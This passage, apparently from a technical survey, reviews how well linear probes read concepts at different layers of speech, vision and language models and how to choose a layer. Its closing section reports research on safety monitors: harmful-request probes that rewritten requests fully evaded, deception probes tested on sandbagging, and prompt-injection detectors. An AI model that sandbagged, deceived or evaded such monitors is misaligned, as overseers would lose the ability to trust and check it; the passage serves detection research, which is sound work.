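The benefit of cutting layers also depends on the test data. Bordes and colleagues trained a classifier on 250 ImageNet classes and probed it for those classes and for others. Probes worked best at the last layer for the training classes, but around the start of the projector for the others. On altered versions of the ImageNet photographs, the average error was 59.0 at the last layer, 58.0 two layers earlier and 63.3 before the projector, so removing the whole projector would have increased the error.

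### What speech models have to predict

wav2vec 2.0 is a self-supervised speech model. A set of convolutional layers first turns the sound into short-range features, and a transformer then processes them. During training, the model has to pick out the true features of a hidden stretch of sound from a set of wrong ones.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared its layers mostly without training classifiers. One of their measures, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), takes a layer's vector $x$ and a second vector $y$, such as the input features, and looks for the weights that maximise

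$$\mathrm{corr}(v \cdot x,\; w \cdot y).$$

It then finds further pairs of weights whose results don't correlate with the earlier ones. The score is a weighted average of the pairs' correlations, with a maximum of 1.

The similarity between the transformer's representations and its input features fell over the first layers and rose again towards the end, apart from an irregularity in the last two layers. The later rise makes sense because the model has to identify features of the input. Information about speech sounds peaked around layers 6 and 7 of the 12-layer model.

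Fine-tuning the model to transcribe speech removed this drift. The top layers changed most, and in the 24-layer model, information about which word was spoken increased in layers 19 to 24. Information about individual speech sounds didn't always increase, and information about word meaning showed no comparable gain. A transcription model has to produce the right letters, so word identity is the most directly useful of the three.

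Pasad and colleagues then tested whether the pretrained top layers were a poor starting point for transcription. When they replaced the weights of the top three layers with random ones before fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, resetting only the top layer lowered it from 11.3% to 10.9%. They used separate data to choose how many layers to reset, so the gains don't come from picking the best of several test results.

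The last two layers scored low partly because the researchers normally tested the model on complete recordings, although it was trained on recordings with hidden stretches. When they hid parts of the recordings and measured only those parts, information about sounds and words increased in the last two layers and decreased in the others. A model of this kind may therefore look worse near its output simply because the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

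#### Separating the loss from the target

*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to 11 models. Models trained to recover their input features generally lost information about sounds and words in their top layers. In HuBERT and similar models, which predict groups of activations from a middle layer of an earlier model, that information was concentrated nearer the output. But the two kinds of model also used different losses, so either the loss or the target could have caused the difference.

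Huo and Dunbar (2025) tested the effects of the training loss and the training targets separately in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They trained 12-layer HuBERT models with either HuBERT's own loss or one like wav2vec 2.0's. The targets were either 100 clusters of acoustic measurements or 500 clusters of layer 6 activations from a model trained on the first set. Switching the loss had no effect comparable to that of switching the targets, so the table describes both losses together.

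| Targets | Word identity: peak | Word identity: last layers | Speech sounds: last layers | Speaker identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic clusters | about 0.60, layers 6 and 7 | falls almost to its starting level | falls sharply after layer 9 | highest in the last layers |
| Layer-6 clusters | about 0.66, layer 9 | falls much less | no sharp fall | drops in the last layers |

A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds of HuBERT together still resembled the models with acoustic targets, so more training wasn't the reason. A third round of HuBERT training, with targets from layer 9 of the second model, further raised the word scores in the last layers and lowered the speaker scores.

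The choice of prediction targets made a large difference, and the targets are part of the training objective, so the title's claim that the objective isn't responsible applies only to the form of the loss. The number of clusters changed along with their source, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the content of the targets. Huo and Dunbar also trained only one model per condition and tested only one model size.

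Their explanation for the speaker scores is less convincing. They point out that the acoustic measurements are designed to leave out differences between speakers. If so, it is odd that speaker identity was easiest to read from the last layers of the models trained to predict those measurements.

### Fine-tuning for a concept

As with image classifiers, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found the last layer best when the probe predicted exactly what the network had learned to output. This held in every architecture tested, both for parity (whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones) and for combining rearrangements of three objects. On a third task, matching two kinds of brackets, the probe was again most accurate at the last layer, but removing its direction had almost no effect there and the largest effect at an earlier layer.

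Fine-tuning doesn't always shift the peak this clearly. In Pinto's tests on drug properties, the last layer was best only somewhat more often after fine-tuning. He ran each fine-tuning experiment only once and used a different kind of predictor than he did on the frozen networks.

Sometimes fine-tuning hardly changes the scores. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes to predict which responses people prefer, using language models before and after preference optimisation (training that makes preferred responses more likely). Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers and was mostly similar in the two versions. It was slightly higher before preference optimisation in Llama 3.2 and after it in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Accuracy differed more between datasets, peaking above 75% on one and levelling off around 60% on another.

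This is a problem for a simple version of the explanation, because the fine-tuning used the same kind of information that the probe predicts. But even after preference optimisation, the model still outputs the next token rather than a judgement of which response is better. The last layer's required output may matter more than the training objective.

### The tunnel effect and neural collapse

Image classifiers trained with labels also lose information in their later layers, especially about pictures unlike their training data. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets and put a linear probe on every layer. They split each network at the first layer where the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, and called the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

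In VGG-19, the tunnel began at layer 7 of 19. The probe's accuracy on the training classes hardly improved after that, but the activations kept changing. The number of directions with noticeable variation fell to about ten, the number of classes. Activations for pictures of the same class moved closer together, and the centres of the classes moved further apart.

This resembles neural collapse, in which training shrinks each class towards a single point. If $x$ is the vector of a picture from class $c$ and $\mu_c$ is the average for that class, then

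$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 \to 0.$$

The classes remain easy to separate, but differences within a class disappear. If every cat has the same vector, a probe on that layer can't distinguish a tabby from a Siamese.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then probed their layers for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked just before the tunnel and then fell. When they trained networks on more classes, the tunnel was shorter and the fall began at a later layer. A network that has to distinguish more classes needs to preserve more differences between pictures, so this fits the idea that the training goal determines what the last layers keep.

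In simple networks without convolutions, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of how many layers the network had. Adding layers only lengthened the tunnel, so the best layer for new data should move to a smaller relative depth. In some other networks, the best layer stays at about the same relative depth. *Listening Forward* (2026) trained three sizes of audio model to predict the next piece of a sound's representation and found that the best layers for recognising sounds were 2, 6 and 11, roughly the middle of each model.

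#### When tunnels appear

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 image classifiers and fitted 8,604 probes to find out how general the effect is. They compared accuracy on new data at the last layer before the output with accuracy at the best layer:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy at the last layer before the output}}{\text{accuracy at the best layer}}.$$

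If the best layer scores 60% and the last layer scores 45%, the network retains 75% of its best score at the last layer. The table gives averages from three of the paired comparisons.

| Change | Retained without the change | Retained with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly crop and flip the training pictures | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Use 11 layers instead of 17 | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Shrink the image grid less in the early layers | 64.9% | 84.4% |

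Harun and colleagues chose each best layer by its test score. This exaggerates the losses, but probably not by enough to explain differences of 14 to 20 points.

The number of classes affected tunnel strength more than the number of pictures per class, which had a relatively small effect. With 10,000 training pictures, networks trained on 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than those trained on 10. In eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the fall was mostly absent, and it was weak in the two ResNet-50s. So the strong tunnels in CIFAR networks are a poor guide to networks trained on larger and more varied data.

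The two studies reached different results on whether the tunnel learns anything specific to the task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the tunnel from the first stage with the one from the second barely changed accuracy on the first five classes, from 92.0% to 92.5%. Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images, and it also fell sharply with larger ones. The later layers of networks trained on harder data therefore seem to do more than compress the output of the earlier layers.

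#### New pictures with the same labels

The best layer can also move when only the test pictures change. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes lower scores in the final layers of vision transformers to differences between the pretraining data and the probing data. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this more directly with 15 models. They fitted probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on pictures with added noise, blur or other damage. As the damage worsened, the best layer moved towards the input and its advantage over the last layer grew.

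Across 18 datasets, the best location's advantage over the last layer correlated at 0.87 with how difficult the dataset was for the last layer. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already nearly perfect can't improve much. On a set of flower photographs, for example, one model's last layer was 99.6% accurate, leaving at most 0.4 points to gain. The best location could also be inside a layer, where some vectors have more activations than the layer's output. The experiment with damaged pictures is better evidence that the data matter, because the model and labels stayed the same.

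### Different late layers from the same goal

Two networks can learn the same labels equally well and still differ greatly in how much their last layers lose. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, changed the temperature $T$ of the softmax function that a classifier applies to its output scores $e_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(e_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/T)}.$$

A higher temperature $T$ brings the probabilities closer together. A network can cancel this exactly by multiplying its scores by $T$, so the lowest possible loss stays the same, but training takes a different path towards it. Starting with smaller output scores has the same effect as raising the temperature.

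The table shows the drop in accuracy on new data from the best layer to the last, relative to the best layer's accuracy, and the number of independent directions in the output scores.

| Training data | Network | Fall: normal | Fall: small initial scores | Directions: normal | Directions: small initial scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 29% | 54% | 9 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 16% | 51% | 99 | 72 |
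| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 5% | 50% | 99 | 27 |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 5% | 22% | 947 | 128 |

According to Masarczyk and colleagues, a network with small initial scores has to increase them quickly to reduce its loss. It does this by aligning a few strong directions across many layers, so that each layer amplifies the previous layer's result. If every layer doubled one direction and left another unchanged, the first would be 1,024 times as strong as the second after ten layers, and the second would contribute very little to the activations.

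Fewer directions can't fully explain the fall, though, because on CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled while the number of directions in the output scores stayed at nine. The earlier layers may have lost directions that this count doesn't include.

The training method can also change how probe scores vary across layers. When Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a method that led to overfitting, probes scored about the same before the projector and at each layer within it. With the recommended settings, the scores differed considerably between layers, although the labels were the same. The order of the training data can also matter. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks, and a probe could clearly tell the tasks apart in the later layers only when the training curriculum was imbalanced.

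The training goal is therefore a better guide to which concepts will become harder to read than to how much their scores will fall. In the speech and SimCLR experiments, changing what the network had to learn moved the scores in the expected direction. But the network's design, the variety of its training data and the training settings can make the fall several times larger or smaller. Scores fell by 5% in one ResNet-50 and by 50% in another, though both were trained on the same labels.

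### How profiles change during training

The later layers of VGG-19 lost most of their directions within the first 75 training steps, long before the network had finished learning. The boundary between extractor and tunnel then stayed in roughly the same place. So the loss of directions is not just a result of training a good classifier for too long.

In language models, some information fades much later. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. One probe predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("run" for "ran"), and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense. In OLMo, lemma accuracy was higher in early versions than in the final model. In Pythia, it fell both with more training and towards the output, while inflection remained easy to predict throughout.

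A model that predicts the next word often needs to know whether the current word is singular or plural, so it makes sense for information about inflection to survive. But the lemma is useful for prediction too, and this explanation was devised after the result was known. The two probes also differ in difficulty, since there are thousands of lemmas and only a few inflections. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, increased with training in both models, so the falling lemma scores don't mean the models became worse at representing language.

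### Whether training changes the early layers

Changing the training goal affects the scores of the early layers less. In Huo and Dunbar's experiment, the two sets of targets produced large differences only from the middle layers onwards. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 also changed the upper layers most, although its convolutional layers were frozen and couldn't change.

One likely reason is that some concepts take several steps to compute, as XOR did in the two-bit network, and rewarding an early layer's final use more strongly doesn't give that layer more steps. In ResNet-34, the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy after 20 layers on CIFAR-10 and after 29 layers on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

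Training can still change how quickly accuracy rises across the layers. Masarczyk and colleagues found that a simple network trained on CIFAR-10 with small initial output scores reached 99% of its last layer's accuracy after 38% of its layers, instead of the usual 75%. With the same change, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 reached that level after 68% of its layers instead of 100%. The researchers trained these networks from the start, so the results don't show that brief fine-tuning would have the same effect.

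Early layers can also lose information when training continues on a new task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They then fitted a new linear classifier for the first five classes to the output of the extractor (the network's early layers), and it was 74.4% accurate. By their definition of the extractor, a linear classifier at the same layer should have scored at least about 87% before the second round of training.

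## Geometry without labels, and how to choose a layer

Most of the scores discussed so far depend on labels. Without labels, a researcher can still measure the shape of the cloud of points that a layer's activation vectors form. That measurement would be enough to choose a layer if probes always worked best at layers with a particular shape. The best such method so far does slightly better than always using the last layer, but it misses the best layer most of the time.

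### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values, which describe how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

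With four equal shares of 0.25, the exponent is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the exponent is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6, because one direction dominates.

Published values are hard to compare because papers define the shares differently. Batra and colleagues use the singular values, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses their squares. Squaring the values in the second example would lower the effective rank from 2.6 to 1.3. Papers also differ in whether each row represents a token from a single text or a whole text.

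### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points in a small neighbourhood. A wire coiled into a spring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. But its effective rank can be close to 3, because the spring extends in three directions.

One way to estimate it uses only distances. For each point $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly within each neighbourhood, the chance that $\mu_i$ exceeds $t$ is $t^{-d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. The average of $\ln \mu_i$ is then $1/d$, which gives the estimate

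$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% further away than its nearest on a flat sheet, but only about 5% further in 20 dimensions.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied a refined version of this method to five language models with 32 layers each. They took passages of 20 tokens from three text collections and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. The vectors had 4,096 activations, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It rose to a peak that usually began around layer 6 or 7 and mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was much smaller when the researchers shuffled the words, and untrained models had none, so the peak depends on what the models learned about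 language.

Probes for sentence length lost accuracy around the start of the peak in intrinsic dimension. Probes for word order, plausible meaning, sentiment and toxicity reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak and stayed fairly constant after it. Intrinsic dimension therefore helped locate where these scores stopped rising, but it couldn't identify one best layer, because many later layers did about as well.

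Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict the next word better. The correlation was 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these included only five models, so it is weak evidence.

### High dimension and compression in the same layers

Other measurements seem to show the opposite, with activations collapsing onto very few directions in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connected this collapse to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention despite carrying little meaning. The usual sink is the marker at the start of a text.

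They traced both effects to the first token's vector, which becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers of many models. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors. Using squared singular values, they proved that the largest share is at least

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

Suppose a text has four tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their effective rank is 4. If the first vector becomes 100 times as long and the other three stay the same, $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 3, so the effective rank falls to 1.003.

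To test the explanation, the researchers removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy (the exponent in the effective-rank formula) stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some models, however, the sinks remained after the compression was gone. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that sinks appear only after the layer where the first token's activations become extremely large.

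The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of vectors. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts, so their data did not include the giant first-token vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the tokens within one text, where the first token dominates. A middle layer's vectors can therefore differ along many dimensions from text to text, while the matrix of token vectors for any single text is almost one-dimensional.

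The giant vector can still distort the input to a probe that averages over tokens. If it is 1,000 times as long as a typical vector, it adds 50 typical lengths to the average of a 20-token text but only 25 to the average of a 40-token text. Text length could then become the largest source of variation in the averages. Leaving out the first token avoids this.

#### Whether compression helps probes

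Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression makes concepts easier to read. In their experiments, scores on text-classification and similar tasks peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression was strongest. These scores were 10 to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. But the experiments only show that high scores and strong compression occur in the same layers. Removing the giant first-token vector from the model and then training probes would test the claim more directly.

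In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse when they tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models built to produce text vectors. Classification scores rose at first, dipped or stalled at 40 to 60% of the depth, and recovered near the end. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the very last. The dip coincided with the lowest entropy, but it also appeared in a model with full attention whose entropy hardly changed with depth, so compression may have little to do with either result.

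Researchers have also used the same theory to support opposite advice. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends reading representations from the DNA model Evo just before compression sets in. Effective rank peaks at layers 9 and 10 and collapses at layer 11, so the paper uses layer 10.

Compression isn't inevitable in a transformer. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a design with narrower middle layers that avoids the collapse seen in an ordinary model. Probing models of both designs trained on the same data could help show whether the compression matters.

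### The Stable Geometry Index

Skean and colleagues found that several label-free measures were strongly related to task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. One was curvature, the average angle by which the path from token to token turns. Their statistic, distance correlation, ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether high or low values of a measure are better. Two curves that both change smoothly with depth can also be strongly related without one explaining the other. A better test is to use the geometry to choose a layer and then check how well a probe performs on that layer.

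Batra and colleagues did this with the Stable Geometry Index, which gives each layer the score

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell.$$

- $R_\ell$ is high when the singular values depart from a power law, which would appear as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.
- $C_\ell$ increases with effective rank.
- $S_\ell$ rewards a low condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value) and a high intrinsic dimension.
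- $P_\ell$ is a bonus for depth, proportional to $d^4(1-d)$, where $d$ is the relative depth. It is highest at $d = 0.8$.

The first three terms come from a tenth of the unlabelled examples. The researchers rescale each measure across a network's layers and choose the layer with the highest total. They tested the index on 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, readout and probe, all from the 25-model survey described earlier.

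| Way of choosing the layer | Average gain over the last layer (points) | Chose the best layer | Chose one of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Effective rank alone | 0.45 | 23.8% | 42.8% |
| Always the last layer | 0.00 | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Intrinsic dimension alone | −0.90 | 15.4% | 34.7% |
| Best layer according to the test labels | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

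The index achieved 40% of the possible gain. It found the exact best layer only 28.5% of the time, whereas random guessing in a 12-layer network would do so about 8% of the time. Many profiles are nearly flat around their peak, so layers near the best one often score almost as well.

A considerable part of the gain comes from the depth bonus rather than geometry. Without the bonus, the gain falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points. The bonus is zero at the last layer, so it always favours an earlier one. The index has no fitted coefficients, but Batra and colleagues compared several versions of the formula on the same 383 combinations, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. In each of the four larger models they also tested, the index beat the last layer on average, by 0.89 to 5.11 points.

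For decoders, the gain was only 0.11 points out of a possible 1.60. Those tests used only multiple-choice questions, so the index might do better on other tasks.

For the same texts, any label-free index gives the same layer for every concept, but in GPT-2-XL negation and credibility peaked 32 layers apart. In the crystal network ORB-v3, a rule that favours variety would have led to one of the last two layers, which are poor choices for density.

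### Ways to choose a layer

#### Testing every layer with labels

A labelled sweep is usually the best choice when there are enough labels. A single run of the network provides the activations of every layer, so the additional work is mainly obtaining the labels and training the probes.

With few labels, a sweep may not distinguish between layers. An accuracy of 80% measured on 200 test examples has a standard error of 2.8 points, almost as large as the average 3.0-point gap between the best and last layers in the encoder experiments.

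#### Using a fixed middle layer or a label-free index

A fixed middle layer can be chosen without any measurement and is a reasonable first guess for many language models, but it is a poor guess for most vision transformers. Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers for the ImageNet classes. In four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. The fifth, AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece in a fixed order, had its highest accuracy in the middle layers.

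The Stable Geometry Index is more flexible because it varies with the model, the data and the readout. It is most useful for encoders and encoder-decoders before labels are available. Once there are a few hundred labels, the layer selected with the index can be one candidate in a small sweep, along with the middle and last layers.

#### Reading several layers at once

The simplest multi-layer probe learns a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer and reads the weighted sum. A more flexible one joins all the vectors end to end, so that every layer has its own matrix:

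$$\hat y_{\mathrm{sum}} = W \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \hat y_{\mathrm{joined}} = \sum_\ell W_\ell h_\ell.$$

A probe on the weighted sum has to use the same directions for every layer, while a probe on the joined layers can use different directions for each. In a transformer, the joined probe can also isolate what a layer added by subtracting the previous layer's vector. But 32 layers with 4,096 activations each give it 131,072 inputs, which makes overfitting likely when labels are scarce.

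Combining all the layers can score lower than using just one. On 191 of the encoder combinations, Batra and colleagues' weighted sum of all layers averaged 0.683, compared with 0.692 for the last layer alone and 0.697 for the layer chosen by their index. The weighted sum could have put almost all its weight on the last layer, so its lower score must come from how the weights were fitted.

Another option is to combine only a few layers. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) propose LOES, a method that uses labels to choose them.

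1. Fit a ridge regression on every layer and pick the layer that predicts the labels best, with a preference for vectors that vary evenly in all directions.
2. Remove from each remaining layer whatever a linear model can already predict from the chosen ones.
3. Fit what is left to the errors of the current prediction, and add the layer that helps most. The score also penalises layers that resemble those already chosen and rewards well-separated classes.
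4. Repeat until the set has the desired number of layers.

In the reported experiments, LOES consistently beat standard ways of using the layers, with larger gains in deeper networks. In one image model, it chose middle layers with high effective rank and evenly spread variance. This is only weak evidence that geometry identifies good layers, because LOES rewards evenly spread variance.

Multi-layer probes are good for detection but less useful for finding where a concept is represented. If two layers contain nearly the same information, a probe can divide its weights between them in many ways without changing its predictions.

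Cross-layer dictionaries are better suited to following a feature through the network. Lawson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder shared across layers, which lets researchers plot a feature's activity against depth directly. Training it takes about as much computing time as training a separate autoencoder for each layer on the same tokens. Its reconstructions lose information, and replacing a layer's activations with them raised the model's prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

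### Choosing layers for safety probes

Companies use probes to flag dangerous requests because a probe reuses activations the model already computes. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares probes for harmful requests at layers 8 and 16 of a language model.

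| Test | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (AUROC) | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Which of two harmless collections a text comes from (AUROC) | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Ordinary harmful requests blocked | 21% | 89% |
| Harmful requests rewritten to evade the defences blocked | 0% | 0% |

Layer 16 is clearly better for ordinary requests. The second row shows that the layer-8 probe responds more to the source or topic of a text than to harm. The layer-16 probe does too, scoring 0.792 where a pure harm detector should score about 0.5. Neither layer protected against the rewritten requests, so the difference between them on familiar data did not predict the results of that test.

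#### Deception in new situations

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested deception probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used layer 15 because probes there had transferred best between kinds of deception in earlier work. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

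The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored between 0.869 and 0.950, using only 100 principal components from the same layer. So the layer contained the information, but the original probe relied on directions that didn't generalize to these datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to a few components while still training it on role-playing. When they chose the components using labels from the new datasets, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.929. When a language model chose them from descriptions of what each component seemed to represent, the score rose to 0.881. For sandbagging, the second method improved the score only from 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing better directions within one layer can therefore matter as much as choosing a better layer.

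#### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent may read. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes to detect these attacks in six open models. In the usual test, the probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

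They then tested the probes on the same moments with the injection removed. The usual probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding similar cases to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. In applications the probe had never seen, the figures were 6% and 10%. But the new probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text in those applications, compared with 95% for the usual one.

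Kale and Vishwanath chose each probe's layer using a fifth of its training data. They took the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the best score, because most layers scored close to 1.0. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but such easy data can't show which layer will work best in a new application. It would be more informative to leave out one of the training applications and choose the layer that scores best on it.

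#### Late layers and thresholds

Some safety probes use the end of the network. *Latent Undertow* (2026) looks for malicious intent in a user's request by reading Llama-3.1-8B's last layer at a single token at the end of the request. It cites evidence that late layers remain competitive on new kinds of data. Yoo and Skapars read the middle of a closely related model, but they studied deception in the model's answers and averaged over the whole answer. Neither choice of layer is a general recommendation for Llama.

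A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe's threshold will work on new data. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a threshold was chosen on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested on a new set that paired each harmless request with a harmful one on the same topic. It blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. This can happen even when a harmful request scores higher than its harmless partner, because both scores can be above the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also describes new kinds of data as an unsolved problem for probes. It cites concurrent work by Cunningham, Wei and their co-authors on probes that read every layer. Reading every layer avoids having to choose one, but it doesn't remove shortcuts in the training data.

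### What a low-scoring layer shows

Suppose a linear probe for deception has an AUROC of 0.60 at layer 4 and 0.90 at layer 16. Someone building a linear detector with the same readout and similar data should use layer 16. If the gap also appears on new data and isn't due to noise, it is fair to say that deception is easier to decode there.

Layer 4 may still contain the information despite its score of 0.60. A nonlinear probe, more training examples or a different readout might find it. If all of these fail at a layer but succeed at an earlier one, the information has probably been lost or become very hard to recover from the vectors tested. In a transformer, other tokens' vectors may still contain it.

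A low score also does not show that a layer is unimportant or a poor place for steering. Researchers have to test both by intervening on the activations.

After a low score for feature matching, it's worth running an ordinary probe on the same layer before concluding that the concept isn't there.

### What to report with a depth profile

Readers need enough detail to tell a change in the network from a change in the measurement. A report should give:

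- the exact model version, the numbering of the layers (including whether layer 0 is the embedding) and the point within each layer where the activations were recorded
- the number of activations per vector and the readout, including whether an average contains the first token
- the source of the labels, the number of examples and how the training and test sets were separated
- the type of probe, the rescaling of the activations and the method for setting the penalty, or the equivalent settings for feature matching
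- the original score at every layer with its uncertainty, as well as the range of layers that are practically tied with the best
- the data used to choose the best layer and its score on separate data, preferably including examples from a different source
- the results of the control experiments at every layer, especially the first and last
- for effective rank or intrinsic dimension, which vectors formed the rows of the matrix, whether their average was subtracted, and whether the shares used singular values or their squares
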